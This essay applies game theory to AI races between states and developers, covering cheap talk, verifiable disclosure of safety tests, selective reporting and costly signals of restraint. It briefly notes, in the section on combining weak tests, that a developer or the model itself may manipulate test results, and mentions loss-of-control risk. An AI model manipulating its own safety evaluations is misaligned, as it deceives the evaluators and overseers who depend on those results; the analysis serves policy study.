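# The Strategic Value of Partial Assurance About a Rival's AI Systems

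## What partial assurance is and when it changes a rival's choice

Partial assurance is information that changes a competitor's belief about a rival's artificial intelligence (AI) programme without making the competitor certain. It can come from a public statement, a published safety test, a visit to a data centre, a satellite photograph, or a delay that costs the rival money. States and AI companies rarely get more complete assurance, because they cannot see inside each other's laboratories and there is little outside evidence of much that they most want to know, such as whether a stronger model exists or whether the rival intends to keep a promise.

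Partial assurance matters most when each of two competitors would slow down if the other probably would too, but neither wants to slow down alone. Both hope to gain from advanced AI, and both fear an accident with it, such as losing control of a system more capable than its makers. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan 2026) models a pause between two leading AI powers this way. Both countries gain if both restrain themselves, but a country that restrains itself alone is exposed to its rival's progress. Mutual racing is still an equilibrium, meaning that neither side would want to change its choice on its own.

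Companies face a version of the same problem. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026), the head of the AI developer Anthropic, committed the company to admitting outside evaluators whatever its competitors did. But he wrote that limits on the speed of development would need coordination among companies in democratic countries and eventually with authoritarian governments.

In a prisoner's dilemma, however, assurance is useless, at least if the two sides play only once, because each does better by racing whatever the other does. Even a competitor certain that its rival was holding back would race. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) models the AI contest this way. Each economy's security equals its own AI capability minus some multiple of its rival's, so slowing down always lowers it. But the formula has no term for a catastrophe that would hit both sides, and the conclusion that racing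 is always better depends largely on that omission.

Katzke and Futerman (2025) argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that if a race to superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) exposes both states to the risk of war or loss of control, each may prefer mutual restraint even to winning. The race is then a trust dilemma, in which each state does best to hold back if the other does and to race if the other races. Both outcomes are stable, and which one occurs depends on what each state expects the other to do.

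*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models two states that each choose to pause or race. Racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe in the model, and the result depends mainly on how bad each state thinks that catastrophe would be. If they think it would be extremely bad, both pause. If they think it would be much less bad, both race, especially when they are closely matched. When one state is ahead, it may pause while the other tries to overtake it. In the remaining case, called Trust, both states prefer a mutual pause to a mutual race, but each fears being the only one to pause. This is the case in which assurance can change the outcome. Roussel and colleagues argue that the perceived severity of catastrophe is rising, citing expert statements, government actions and opinion polls, though polls are weak evidence of the payoffs on which governments act.

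### What a competitor wants to know, and how it can learn it

Game theorists use the word *type* for a hidden trait that one player wants to know about another. Several traits of an AI programme matter to a rival, and evidence about one is often poor evidence about the rest.

Capability is how advanced the rival's systems are and how fast they improve. Safety is how likely those systems are to do harm that their makers did not intend, and a competitor has reason to care about it even without a contest, since a loss of control threatens everyone. Intentions are what the rival plans to do, and compliance is whether it is doing what it promised. A test showing that a model refuses to help make a bioweapon is evidence about safety, but not about whether the company is training a model ten times larger. More knowledge doesn't always reduce tension, either. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in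 International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) shows that news that a rival is close behind can lead both sides to cut back on safety.

A statement is cheap talk if the sender loses nothing by making it and nobody can check it, so a programme of any type could issue it. Verifiable disclosure is evidence that a rival can withhold but not fake, such as the result of a test that an outside laboratory ran on the model itself. A costly signal is an act that a sender of the wrong type would lose too much by copying. Kydd (2000), in *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation*, found that costly signals can reassure if trustworthy states will take bigger risks to cooperate than untrustworthy ones. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, defines the term more broadly, as any statement or action whose sender would suffer a political, reputational or monetary loss by going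 back on it, so a public promise can qualify if breaking it would harm the sender.

A competitor can also gather its own evidence with satellites, spies or inspectors. This is imperfect monitoring because it can miss a violation, raise a false alarm, or detect a real violation too late to help.

### The action threshold

A competitor's prior is the probability it assigns to a rival's type before seeing a piece of evidence, and its posterior is the probability it assigns afterwards. It holds back if its posterior probability that the rival is restrained exceeds its action threshold, the probability above which holding back is better than racing. If holding back is better than racing by G when the rival also holds back, and worse by L when the rival races, the threshold is L / (G + L).

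The threshold can be almost anywhere between 0 and 100%. Katzke and Futerman illustrate their trust dilemma with a payoff of 10 to each state if both hold back and 1 to each if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. So G is 8 and L is 1, and a state should hold back if it thinks its rival is more than about 11% likely to do the same. They also imagine a United States that sees a 10% risk of losing control of its own superintelligence and a 20% chance that China will build one if America abstains. They treat the two disasters as equally bad, so America builds, and would abstain only if it became more than 90% sure of Chinese restraint. It is already 80% sure, so it needs evidence that cuts its doubt by more than half, but not proof.

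### One test at two different stakes

In an invented example, competitor A gets 2 from holding back if its rival B also holds back, and minus 3 if B does not. A gets 0 from racing. A's threshold for holding back is therefore 3 / (2 + 3), or 60%. A thinks B is equally likely to be restrained, meaning that it will hold back, or unrestrained. This prior of 50% is below the threshold, so A races and gets 0.

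Suppose A can now see the result of a free test of B's programme. Restrained programmes pass it 90% of the time and unrestrained ones 30% of the time. If B's programme passes, Bayes' rule gives the probability that it is restrained as the probability that a programme is restrained and passes, divided by the probability that a programme passes.

(0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.3) = 0.45 / 0.60 = 75%

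A fail lowers A's belief that B is restrained to 12.5%, so A holds back after a pass and races after a fail. After a pass, A's belief is 75%, and holding back has an expected payoff of 0.75 × 2 − 0.25 × 3 = 0.75. B passes 60% of the time, so the test is worth 0.45 on average. Perfect information would be worth 1, because A would get 2 in the half of cases where B is restrained. A test that passes nearly a third of unrestrained programmes therefore has almost half the value of perfect information. A is still not safe after a pass, because one pass in four comes from an unrestrained rival.

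If A's loss rises from 3 to 8, the threshold becomes 8 / 10, or 80%. A pass still brings A's estimate only to 75%, so A races whether the result is a pass or a fail. The test is therefore worth nothing to A, although perfect information would still be worth 1.

The same test moves A's belief exactly as far as before, but it does not affect A's choice. It also carries the same amount of information, as measured in *Value of information in noncooperative games* (Bertschinger, Wolpert and colleagues, 2014) by the average change in the likelihoods a player assigns. According to Hirshleifer's *The Private and Social Value of Information* (1971), information has value only if it can affect action.

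The prior matters as much as the stakes. With the loss at 8 and a prior of 60% instead of 50%, a pass raises A's trust in B to 82%, just over the threshold for holding back, and the test is worth 0.12. The test can also be useless when A already trusts B enough. If the loss is 3 and A starts out 95% sure of B, even a fail leaves A at 73%, and A holds back regardless. The test can change A's decision only when the prior is between about 33% and 91% for a loss of 3, or between about 57% and 97% for a loss of 8. To judge what an evaluation or inspection is worth, a competitor therefore has to consider its prior and the stakes as well as the test's accuracy.

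Weak tests can also be useful in combination. Suppose the loss is still 8 and the prior 50%, but A now has two such tests with independent errors. If the rival passes both, A's belief that it is restrained rises to 90%. The pair is worth 0.45, even though either test alone is worth nothing. Independence is hard to achieve, however, because an AI developer, or the model itself, may be able to manipulate a result. If one trick gets an unrestrained programme through both tests, the second adds nothing.

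### When information hurts

Free information never leaves a decision-maker acting alone worse off, because it can be ignored, as *Comparison of Information Structures for Zero-Sum Games* (Hogeboom-Burr and Yüksel, 2020) notes. The statistician David Blackwell formalized this idea in 1953, showing that adding noise to a signal can never raise the expected payoff of someone who uses the signal rationally.

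The example so far has taken B's type as given and assumed that A's test doesn't affect B's conduct. A real rival knows that others are watching it and acts on what it expects them to conclude, so the guarantee fails.

Hirshleifer's paper is an early statement of the problem. In its model, people hold claims to corn that pay out in one of two possible futures, one good and one bad. A person who learns privately that the good future is coming can sell the claims that will be worthless and finish with 333 units of corn instead of 200. If everyone learns it at once, prices adjust and each person finishes with the same 200. Where people start with different holdings, public news can do harm because it enriches some and impoverishes others before they can trade the risk away, so a cautious community would pay a well-informed outsider to keep quiet. Hirshleifer adds that if people can also change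 what they produce, better production may make up for the added risk.

Hogeboom-Burr and Yüksel borrow a simpler case from earlier work. Two players guess aloud, one after the other, whether a card is red or black. If they name the same colour, each gets $2. If they differ, the one who is right gets $6 and the other gets nothing. If neither knows the card, the second player always contradicts the first, and each can expect $3. If both see the card, each names the true colour and gets $2.

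The same thing can happen to competitors who would otherwise cooperate. Suppose A's loss is 3 again and A begins 90% sure that B is restrained. A will hold back without any test, and a restrained B that expects this will hold back too. But suppose B would lose 20, not 3, by holding back alone, which raises B's own threshold to 91%. A's intelligence service now acquires the test, and B knows this but will never see the result. A fail would cut A's belief to 56%, below its threshold of 60%, and A would race. Since restrained programmes fail the test one time in ten, a restrained B can be only 90% sure that A will hold back. This is just below B's threshold, so B races, and A expects this and races too. Both get 0, whereas without the test A could expect 1.5 and a restrained B could expect 2.

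A cannot restore cooperation by promising to ignore a fail, because once it saw one, it would do better to act on it. The figures in this example are deliberately close to the threshold, and cooperation would survive the test if B stood to lose 15. Bertschinger and colleagues describe the same problem in a market with two manufacturers. A firm that sees its competitor's output before choosing its own earns less than if it had chosen without that information, because the competitor knows its output will be seen and produces more, leaving the firm to cut back.

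The extent to which the information itself causes the harm is debatable. In *The positive value of information*, Neyman (1991) objected that such examples compare the equilibria of two different games. Neyman showed that if both situations are part of one larger game and only one player learns more, that player cannot end up worse off. In the example, A suffers because B knows about the test. If A's service had kept the test secret, B would have held back and A would have ended up slightly better off. This result is more useful to spies than to the designers of agreements, whose inspections have to work in the open.

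In a zero-sum game, where one side's gain is exactly the other's loss, more information never hurts the player who receives it. *Positive value of information in games* (Bassan, Gossner and colleagues, 2003) describes another class of games, in which more information benefits everyone because a single outcome is best for all. Competition between AI rivals fits neither class well. The rivals share an interest in avoiding catastrophe but compete for whatever the winner gets, and a competitor unsure of its rival's type cannot assume that the rival prefers mutual restraint to every other outcome.

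## When words and published evidence are believed

A competitor could ask its rival what type it is. The rival knows the answer but cares how the competitor will use it, so the competitor has to consider whether a rival of another type would have given the same reply.

*Cheap Talk* (Farrell and Rabin 1996) gives the example of Sally, who applies to a company that has one demanding job and one easy one. If Sally would enjoy only the job that suits her ability, she has no reason to lie about her ability, and the company can believe her. If she wants the demanding job whatever her ability, she will always claim high ability, and the company learns nothing from her claim. A developer's claim to be restrained is like Sally's claim in the second case, because an unrestrained developer would also want its rivals to hold back.

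### How much words can convey

Crawford and Sobel's *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982) models a sender who knows a fact and sends a message to a receiver, who then takes an action that affects them both. The paper proves that when their interests overlap only partly, the sender in effect divides the range of possible facts into intervals and reveals only which interval the truth lies in.

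Wolitzky's (2024) MIT teaching slides, *Lecture 4*, give a version that is easy to calculate. Suppose the danger of a new kind of AI system is equally likely to be any number from 0 to 1, and only its developer knows the number. A rival wants its level of caution to equal the danger, but the developer wants the rival's caution to be 0.1 higher. If the rival took the developer's figures at face value, the developer would add 0.1 to each of them. If the rival learned to subtract 0.1, the developer would add 0.2, so no precise figure is credible.

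A vague message can be believed, though. Suppose the developer says only whether the danger is above or below 0.3, and the rival sets its caution at the middle of the interval, which is 0.15 or 0.65. A developer that knows the danger is 0.2 would like the rival's caution to be 0.3. Since 0.15 is closer to 0.3 than 0.65 is, the developer tells the truth. It would exaggerate a little if it could, but saying "above 0.3" would make the rival much more cautious than the developer wants.

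The wider the gap between what the two sides want, the vaguer the talk has to be. Up to three different messages are credible if the developer wants only 0.05 of extra caution, but none is credible if it wants 0.25 or more. There is also always an equilibrium in which the receiver ignores every message, so the sender has no reason to choose its words with care. Farrell and Rabin consider this outcome implausible when the two sides share a language and the sender has no reason to lie.

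### Aumann's objection

Promises raise a further difficulty, which the game theorist Robert Aumann described in *Nash equilibria are not self-enforcing* (1990). Two hunters each choose between stag and rabbits. If both choose stag, each gets 9. If both choose rabbits, each gets 7. If they choose differently, the stag hunter gets 0 and the rabbit hunter gets 8. A hunter should therefore choose stag only if the other is at least 87.5% likely to do the same.

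Farrell and Rabin call the hunters Artemis and Calliope. If Artemis promises to hunt stag and thinks Calliope believes her, she does best to keep the promise, because she gets 9 instead of 8. But if she has already decided to hunt rabbits, she still wants Calliope to hunt stag, because she then gets 8 instead of 7. She would make the promise either way. Aumann concluded that an agreement to hunt stag "conveys no information about what the players will do" (quoted in Charness 2000, *Self-Serving Cheap Talk*).

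An AI race has the same feature if a state that races does better when its rival holds back. In Katzke and Futerman's illustration, a racing state gets 2 if the other holds back and 1 if both race, so even a state certain to race gains from promising restraint. The objection would fail only if a racing state did not care what its rival did, which is unlikely in a contest over military or commercial advantage.

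Farrell and Rabin accepted Aumann's logic but suspected that talk would still help the hunters. Farrell had earlier suggested that the order of events matters. Someone who chooses an action before sending a message has reason to mislead, whereas someone who speaks first may then choose an action on the basis that the message was believed. Charness's experiment supports this, since talk helped most when it came before the choice. By that reasoning, a rival should give a developer's promise of restraint less weight if the developer has already begun training its next model than if it is still deciding whether to do so.

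### How talk can prevent an arms race

Baliga and Sjöström's *Arms Races and Negotiations* (2004) showed that talk can convey information even where Aumann's objection seems to rule it out. In their model, two countries choose at the same time whether to build new weapons. A country that stays unarmed while the other arms loses *d*. A country that arms alone gains a small amount *μ*, but arming always has a cost, and only the country itself knows its cost. Countries whose cost is below *μ* arm whatever the other does. All others would rather stay unarmed if they were sure the other side would too.

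A few countries of the aggressive type can be enough to make everyone arm. In an invented example, *d* is 10, *μ* is 0.4, and costs are spread evenly from 0 to 8. Only 5% of countries have a cost below 0.4. But a country that expects the other to arm with probability *p* does better to arm if its cost is below 0.4 × (1 − *p*) + 10 × *p*. When *p* is 5%, that threshold is 0.88, so 11% of countries arm. Knowing that, 18% arm, then 27%, 37%, 50%, 65% and 82%, until every country does. Baliga and Sjöström prove that this happens whenever the share of countries with a cost below any level *c*, multiplied by *d*, is at least *c*. If low-cost countries are rare enough that this condition fails, and *μ* is small, there is also an equilibrium in which some countries stay unarmed.

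Now suppose each country first announces that it is a "Dove" or a "Hawk", and the announcement does not itself change its payoff. If the more aggressive half of countries said Hawk and the rest said Dove, the talk would fail, because a country that hears Hawk will arm in self-defence, so aggressive countries would rather say Dove. Solving Baliga and Sjöström's equations for the invented example gives an equilibrium with three groups of countries.

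| Type | Cost of arming | Share of countries | Announcement | What it then does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very tough | Below 1.5 | 19% | Dove | Arms whatever the other side said |
| Fairly tough | 1.5 to 2.9 | 17% | Hawk | Arms unless the other side also said Hawk |
| Normal | Above 2.9 | 64% | Dove | Arms only if the other side said Hawk |

Very tough countries say Dove because they want to arm while the other side stays unarmed. Normal countries say Dove because saying Hawk would draw them into more arms races. Fairly tough countries say Hawk because they most want to match the other side, and saying Hawk lets them predict what it will do. If both sides say Hawk, both stay unarmed, and if one says Hawk and the other says Dove, both arm. If a fairly tough country said Dove and the other side did too, it would not know whether the other side was sincere.

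Hearing Dove raises a country's belief that its rival is normal only from 64% to 77%. The announcement works mainly by removing the fairly tough countries, which would have been the next to arm in the chain. A 23% risk that the other Dove will arm leads a country to arm only if its cost is below about 2.6, and every normal country's cost is higher.

Without talk, both countries always arm, but with it, both stay unarmed 44% of the time in the example, both arm 32%, and only one arms 24%. Baliga and Sjöström's main result is that the chance of an arms race falls towards zero as always-aggressive types become rarer, but in this example it falls slowly. If those types make up 0.5% of countries instead of 5%, both stay unarmed 73% of the time, and if they make up 0.05%, about 90% of the time.

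The result has other limits. Normal countries sometimes disarm when facing an insincere Dove, and Baliga and Sjöström show that no system of cheap talk can prevent this without making an arms race certain. Their example of an insincere dovish strategy is Hitler's 1935 naval accord with Britain. Both sides also have to understand that two hawkish statements lead to restraint while one hawkish and one dovish statement lead to an arms race, which seems a lot to expect of governments. The model also assumes that arming first brings little gain. If a small lead in AI is likely to decide the contest, many more states would race whatever they heard.

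Proof would achieve more than talk. Baliga and Sjöström note that the chain reaction cannot start if one country's preferences are common knowledge. In the example, suppose one country could prove its cost of arming. In 89% of cases the cost would be above 0.88, high enough for it to stay unarmed despite the 5% risk of an aggressive opponent. The 95% of opponents who are not aggressive could then safely stay unarmed too. Proof from just one country would therefore keep both unarmed about 85% of the time.

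### Why silence can be bad news

A sender can withhold bad results even when whatever it discloses can be verified. Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, and the economist Sanford Grossman, at about the same time, showed that under some conditions the sender gains nothing from being able to withhold results.

Suppose four developers have run the same safety test and scored 90, 70, 50 and 30. Each wants its rivals to think its score is as high as possible. If none publishes, rivals expect the average, 60, from each of them, so the developer with 90 gains by publishing. Once it does, rivals expect 50 from the remaining three, so the developer with 70 publishes. That lowers the expectation to 40, and the developer with 50 publishes. Only the developer with 30 is left, and it can't hide its score because rivals know that anyone with a better one would have published it. Economists call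 this unravelling.

In Milgrom's model, a salesman can conceal facts about a product but cannot lie about them. In equilibrium, the buyer assumes the worst about anything the salesman leaves out, so the salesman reveals everything that matters.

In that model, the buyer purchases more whenever its opinion improves. A competitor deciding whether to race can only race or hold back. Suppose the four scores are instead probabilities that a developer is restrained, and a rival holds back if it thinks restraint is more than 55% likely. If all four stay silent, the rival puts the probability at 60% and holds back. No developer gains by publishing, unless it values trust for some other reason, and the rival learns nothing. If the rival's threshold is 65%, it races when all four stay silent, so the developers at 90% and 70% publish. The other two may stay silent, but the rival no longer needs their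 results to decide. A rival already inclined to trust may therefore receive less evidence than a suspicious one.

### When unravelling fails

In *Quality Disclosure and Certification* (2010), Dranove and Jin review research on how sellers reveal quality and ask why sellers do not disclose it voluntarily, although theory predicts that they will. One answer is that buyers may not know whether there is anything to disclose. Milgrom pointed out that his result holds only if the buyer can check a statement such as "I have reported everything I know".

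*Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information* (Dye, 1985) offers theories of why company managers withhold information that would not help a competitor. In the best known, investors are unsure whether the manager has any information. Suppose half of developers have not run the safety test, and rivals cannot tell which. An untested developer's expected score is 60, the average. If the developers with 50 and 30 keep quiet, rivals expect about 53 from a silent developer, so the developer with 50 is better off hiding its score. If only a tenth of developers were untested, rivals would expect 39 from a silent developer, and only the one with 30 would hide. The developer with 50 hides its score when more than a third of developers are untested.

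A developer is therefore more likely to publish bad results when its rivals are likely to find out that it ran a test. Dye's later paper, *Investor Sophistication and Voluntary Disclosures*, shows that firms disclose worse news as investors become more likely to know whether the firm has received information. In the example where half of developers are untested, the developer that scored 50 does better to publish if rivals have more than a one in three chance of learning that it has a result, even if they would not learn the score. So spies or a public register of tests could help a competitor without revealing any results.

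Unravelling can also fail when publishing itself disadvantages the developer. Banerjee, Marinovic and Smith (2021), in *Disclosing to informed traders*, find that when disclosure is costly and investors know a manager is informed, the manager discloses only sufficiently good news. If publishing is as bad for a developer as losing 15 points of trust, the developer with 50 would end up with the equivalent of 35 by publishing, but can have 40 by staying silent alongside the developer with 30.

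Disclosure might take an AI developer time, expose a weakness, or help people who want to misuse the model. It might also provoke a reaction from the rival. In Ding (2026), *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals*, more advanced laboratories withhold verified warnings more often because they have more to lose if a rival speeds up, so silence is partly a sign of strength. Senders with a high reputation may also keep quiet to avoid looking too eager, since Harbaugh and To (2005) found that the worst sender with a piece of good news is the keenest to announce it.

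### Choosing which tests to run and report

A developer usually decides which tests to run, how often to repeat them, and which results to publish. *Private Experimentation, Data Truncation, and Verifiable Disclosure* (Lou, 2023) models a sender in this position, who can prove each result but not that there are no others.

In the earlier example, a pass on a single test raised the rival's belief from 50% to 75%, because 90% of restrained programmes pass it and only 30% of unrestrained ones do. Suppose the developer can run the test five times, with independent errors, and publish one pass. A restrained programme will almost certainly have a pass to show, but so will 83% of unrestrained ones. The published pass now raises the rival's belief only to 55%, which is below the 60% it needed to hold back. If the rival could see all five results and only one was a pass, it would be more than 99%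 sure that the programme was unrestrained.

Publishing many results doesn't prove openness either. *Bayesian Persuasion with Selective Disclosure* (2026) describes an equilibrium in which some senders run a series of uninformative experiments and disclose every outcome. They then run one more experiment that settles the question, and publish the result only if it suits them.

Selective disclosure can also undermine sincere warnings. *A model of early warning systems in an AI race* (2026) finds that rivals may stop trusting shared evidence when laboratories choose what to disclose to make a danger look more severe. In this model, a warning is most credible to a rival that is close to being able to verify the evidence itself.

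An omission is not always suspicious, because the audience may be able to absorb only a few facts. Milgrom also considered this case, in which the salesman reports the most favourable facts and the buyer assumes the others are no better than the worst of those reported. If a developer has space for three of ten comparable results and publishes scores of 90, 88 and 85, a rival should assume the other seven are 85 or lower. This is much milder than assuming they are all terrible, but the rival has to know that there were ten results.

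### What a rival should infer from a missing result

When a developer publishes some evaluations of a new model but omits one that its rivals wanted to see, a rational rival should first estimate how likely it is that the result exists. If the test is cheap and the developer published it for earlier models, the result very probably exists, and the rival should expect a score close to the worst. If the test is new or takes months, the rival can infer much less from the omission. In the example, the omission lowered the expected score from 60 to 39 when nine in ten developers had a result, but only to 53 when half did.

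The rival should then ask what harm or difficulty publication would have caused. A developer has a good reason not to publish the details of a test that shows how a model could help make a weapon. That reason explains missing details better than a missing score, since the developer could often release a summary or let an outsider confirm the result. The rival should give more weight to the omission when the developer had a safe and easy way to publish.

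A missing result suggests different things for different traits. Presumably all developers want rivals to think their systems are safe, so a missing safety result is usually bad news about safety. With capability, a developer might want rivals to think it is far ahead, so that they give up, or behind, so that they relax. If a rival does not know which, a missing capability score could hide either an embarrassing failure or a breakthrough.

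### Committing to publish in advance

A developer can avoid some of these suspicions by promising, before it runs a test, to publish the result whatever it is. In the example of the repeated test, a rival that started at 50% learned too little from a selected pass to hold back. If the developer commits to running the test once and publishing the result, the rival holds back after a pass. When the developer is restrained, its rival then holds back 90% of the time instead of never.

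The commitment itself is weak evidence. An unrestrained developer would make it too, because a 30% chance of passing is better than none. The rival learns about the developer's type from the result.

A developer that its rivals already trust has no such incentive. A rival that is 70% confident the developer is restrained will hold back without any test, but a failed test would cut its confidence to 25% and it would race. Even a restrained developer would have a 10% chance of failing and nothing to gain from passing. Voluntary commitments are therefore most attractive to developers under suspicion, which is an argument for applying a rule to everyone.

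To be useful, a commitment has to cover the number of attempts as well as the results, and someone other than the developer has to be able to check it. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) describes a range of arrangements for outside reviewers working inside AI companies. A company might disclose only that a review took place, without revealing what the reviewers found. Under a stronger arrangement, the company has a limited time to correct factual errors and ask for sensitive passages to be removed, but the reviewers keep editorial control. The company then cannot choose to suppress an unfavourable conclusion, although it could still use removal requests to hide one.

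A promise gives a rival less assurance if the developer can quietly rewrite it. *Silent Revision* (2026) measures undisclosed changes to developers' published safety frameworks and argues that companies should disclose both these revisions and audit findings. When an evaluation is missing, a rival that sees only the current version of a policy cannot tell whether the developer broke a promise or withdrew it first.

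Sometimes a sender would do better to commit to silence. *Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety* (2026) gives an example in which a defender is either strong or weak and an attacker chooses between a major attack, a minor one and none. An AI system that wants to help knows the defender's strength and can prove it publicly. When the defender is strong, the system publishes the proof and the attacker stays away. But the attacker then takes silence as a sign of weakness and launches a major attack. On average, the defender is worse off than if the system had known nothing. The defender could avoid this loss by having the system commit in advance to reveal nothing in either case. AI developers could face the same problem if all those with good defences published proof of them.

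## Costly signals of restraint

Published test results are weak evidence of how an AI system's owner would use a lead over everyone else, so a government or developer that wants its rivals to trust it with one has to send a costly signal. Political scientists developed the theory of such signals mostly for governments that wanted to look ready to fight, and it needs changes to fit governments that want to look harmless.

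Fearon (1997), in *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests*, distinguished two kinds of costly signal. A leader sinks costs by spending money that can't be recovered whatever the leader decides later, such as by mobilising troops. A leader ties hands by creating a penalty for later breaking a promise or dropping a threat, for instance by making it in public so that voters would punish a retreat. In Fearon's models, leaders never bluff with either signal. They do better on average by tying their hands than by sinking costs, although tying hands brings a greater risk of war.

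Many real acts combine a sunk cost with a change in the incentive to fight. Slantchev (2005), in *Military Coercion in Interstate Crises*, pointed out that mobilisation costs money whatever happens and also improves the odds of winning a war. Bluffing becomes possible in a model with both effects.

### Four kinds of cost

*Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms* (Quek 2020) classifies signals by whether the sender bears the cost immediately or later, and whether the sender's later conduct changes that cost. This gives four kinds of cost instead of Fearon's two. The table has an AI example of each.

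| | The bill is the same whatever the sender does later | The bill depends on what the sender does later |
|---|---|---|
| **The sender pays now** | Sunk cost: a developer holds back a finished model for three months and loses the sales | Reducible cost: a state moves AI chips to a neutral country and loses them if it breaks its promise |
| **The sender pays later** | Instalment cost: a state signs a binding ten-year contract to fund safety research | Tied hands: a president publicly promises not to use AI against other states' sovereignty and would lose allies by doing so |

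Instalments on a signal can add up to more than the initial outlay. Quek puts the total cost of equipping airbases abroad to store American nuclear weapons at $384 million, and the cost of maintaining a single nuclear base at about $260 million a year. But a sender may stop paying, so a rival should give future instalments less weight than money already spent.

Quek's example of a reducible cost is a bomb shelter, which is expensive to build but makes war less costly. A state that builds shelters recovers some of the expense if it fights, so its threat to fight becomes more believable. Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, reverse the idea for AI, so that a state recovers its costs only if it does not exploit its lead.

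### Showing restraint instead of resolve

A government that is building powerful AI and fears how others will react wants them to think its aims are compatible with theirs. Political scientists call this problem reassurance. In a territorial dispute, by contrast, a government wants its opponent to think it is determined. Kydd studied reassurance as a two-round game, which Yoder and Haynes (2020) set out with simple numbers in *Signaling Under the Security Dilemma*.

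In each of two rounds, two players simultaneously choose whether to cooperate. A benign player gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if it exploits the other's cooperation. These payoffs are reversed for a hostile player. Either type gets 0 if neither cooperates and −1 if it cooperates alone. These payoffs apply in full in the second round, but the first round is played for only a fraction of them.

In a single round, a benign player should cooperate only if it thinks the other is at least 50% likely to be benign. Suppose each thinks the chance is only 20%. They can still learn to trust each other over two rounds if the stakes in the first are between 40% and 67% of those in the second. Below 40%, a hostile player would cooperate at first, because it gives up little and hopes to exploit the other player in the second round. Above 67%, a benign player would not risk cooperating. Between these limits,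 only benign players cooperate in the first round, so each player's first move reveals its type.

Kydd concluded that a suitable first step always exists, however little the players trust each other. With these payoffs, though, the range of suitable first steps narrows quickly as trust falls. If each player thinks the other is only 5% likely to be benign, the first round has to be worth between 10% and 11.1% of the second. Two governments with no agreed measure of what is at stake would struggle to choose a first step that precisely. In Yoder and Haynes's laboratory test, players cooperated less often than the theory predicts.

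Costly signals of restraint work because a hostile player gives up more by cooperating than a benign one does, since it could gain by exploiting the other at once. Yoder (2026) argues in *Reassurance versus coercive bargaining* that such signals often fail when one side's power is growing. A rising state with hostile aims does better to cooperate while it is weak and pursue those aims once it is strong. In the early 2000s, China cooperated with American-led institutions, as either a benign China or a hostile one that wanted to keep growing unopposed would have done. American observers could not tell which they faced, and the United States hedged by competing.

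Yoder gives two more reasons why showing restraint is harder than showing resolve. First, a government that intends to fight loses nothing by staking its reputation on a threat, because it will never have to back down, whereas restraint usually has drawbacks even for honest governments. A state that cuts its forces to reassure one rival becomes more exposed to others, and a company that slows its AI development to reassure one competitor falls behind all of them. Second, voters are less likely to punish a leader for breaking a promise of restraint to a rival than for retreating from a threat.

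Rivals may also misread why a state is cooperating. A government that accepts limits on military drones may not care much about drones. If so, a rival can learn little from its signature about how that government would use a far more capable AI system.

### Who would pay more for trust

In an invented example, a rival will attack an AI programme unless the rival trusts the people who run it. The programme would lose 2 in the conflict, so a restrained programme values the rival's trust at 2. An exploitative programme, which plans to use its lead to dominate the rival, would gain another 8 from doing so and therefore values trust at 10.

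Suppose a programme, which may be restrained or exploitative, can try to win a rival's trust by paying an up-front cost. Both types would pay a cost of 1, and neither would pay 11. Only the exploitative type would pay 5, so a rational rival that saw that payment should become more suspicious. There is no up-front cost that only the restrained type would pay, because any cost that deters the exploitative type also deters the restrained one.

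The restrained programme would accept a penalty of any size that falls only on exploitation, since it will never incur it. The exploitative programme would gain 10 from winning trust and exploiting its lead, so a penalty of 11 would leave it with a net loss of 1. If it wants trust only to exploit it, it will refuse the penalty, and the refusal will reveal that it is exploitative.

But an exploitative programme might accept the penalty and then refrain from exploiting its lead, because avoiding the conflict is still worth 2. If so, both programmes accept any penalty above 8, and neither exploits its lead. The rival still does not know which type it faces, but it only needs to know whether the penalty is large enough and whether anyone could collect it.

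### When the lead lies in the future

Patell and Guest prove these results for a more general game. They consider the possibility that the United States will develop AI powerful enough to threaten other countries' survival, or that other countries will expect this and attack first. They reverse Fearon's game so that a state signals its willingness to show restraint instead of its willingness to fight. The state knows whether it is restrained or aggressive and chooses a signal. Its adversary sees the signal and decides whether to attack. If the adversary waits, the state gains an overwhelming advantage and decides whether to exploit it.

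Neither sunk costs nor instalment costs can separate the two types in this game, since an aggressive state always has more to gain than a restrained one from avoiding an attack. Tied hands and reducible costs can make both types hold back if the penalty is at least as large as the gain from exploitation. They separate the types only if the aggressive state prefers a war now to leaving its advantage unused, perhaps because it fears that its adversary will catch up.

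A sunk cost can make a threat more credible because a bluffer who pays it may still have to fight a costly war. But a state with an overwhelming advantage would face no comparable danger if it broke a promise of restraint.

Even a penalty may fail to deter exploitation, because the gain would come in a future where the state is far stronger and richer than today. Patell and Guest call this the power-shift problem. In the example, a penalty of 11 is enough when domination is worth 8, but not if advanced AI raises that value to 40. A state that no longer needed allies would care less about foreign disapproval, and a sum that looks huge now might look small after years of rapid growth.

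Patell and Guest therefore look for collateral that will keep its value. They suggest that the United States could house many of its AI chips in a country it has little control over. American users could still use the chips remotely, but the host could seize or destroy them if the United States broke its commitment. Chips have an advantage over a deposit of money because they should become more valuable as AI does. Using them also avoids the question of when to return the deposit, since an aggressive state could wait for a fixed return date and then attack.

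A state strong enough to overpower its adversary might also be strong enough to take the chips back, but it would have to do so while attacking the adversary and before the host could destroy the chips. The larger difficulty is political. Patell and Guest think the United States is very unlikely to agree today to measures that limit its sovereignty so much. A deposit small enough for the United States to accept may be too small to deter exploitation.

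Another of their ideas is an automatic penalty, such as a switch that cuts power to important military data centres if the United States strikes first. They see a partial precedent in the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran, under which United Nations sanctions would return automatically after a complaint unless the Security Council voted to keep them lifted. A false alarm could be disastrous, and an adversary would have reason to cause one.

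### Removing the option to exploit

If no penalty is large enough, a state could try to make exploitation impossible. Patell and Guest call such measures foreclosure guarantees. A state might build AI systems that cannot design decisive weapons, or that refuse to do so even when their own government asks. It could also build weapons that fire only in response to an attack, or that shut down when they cross a border.

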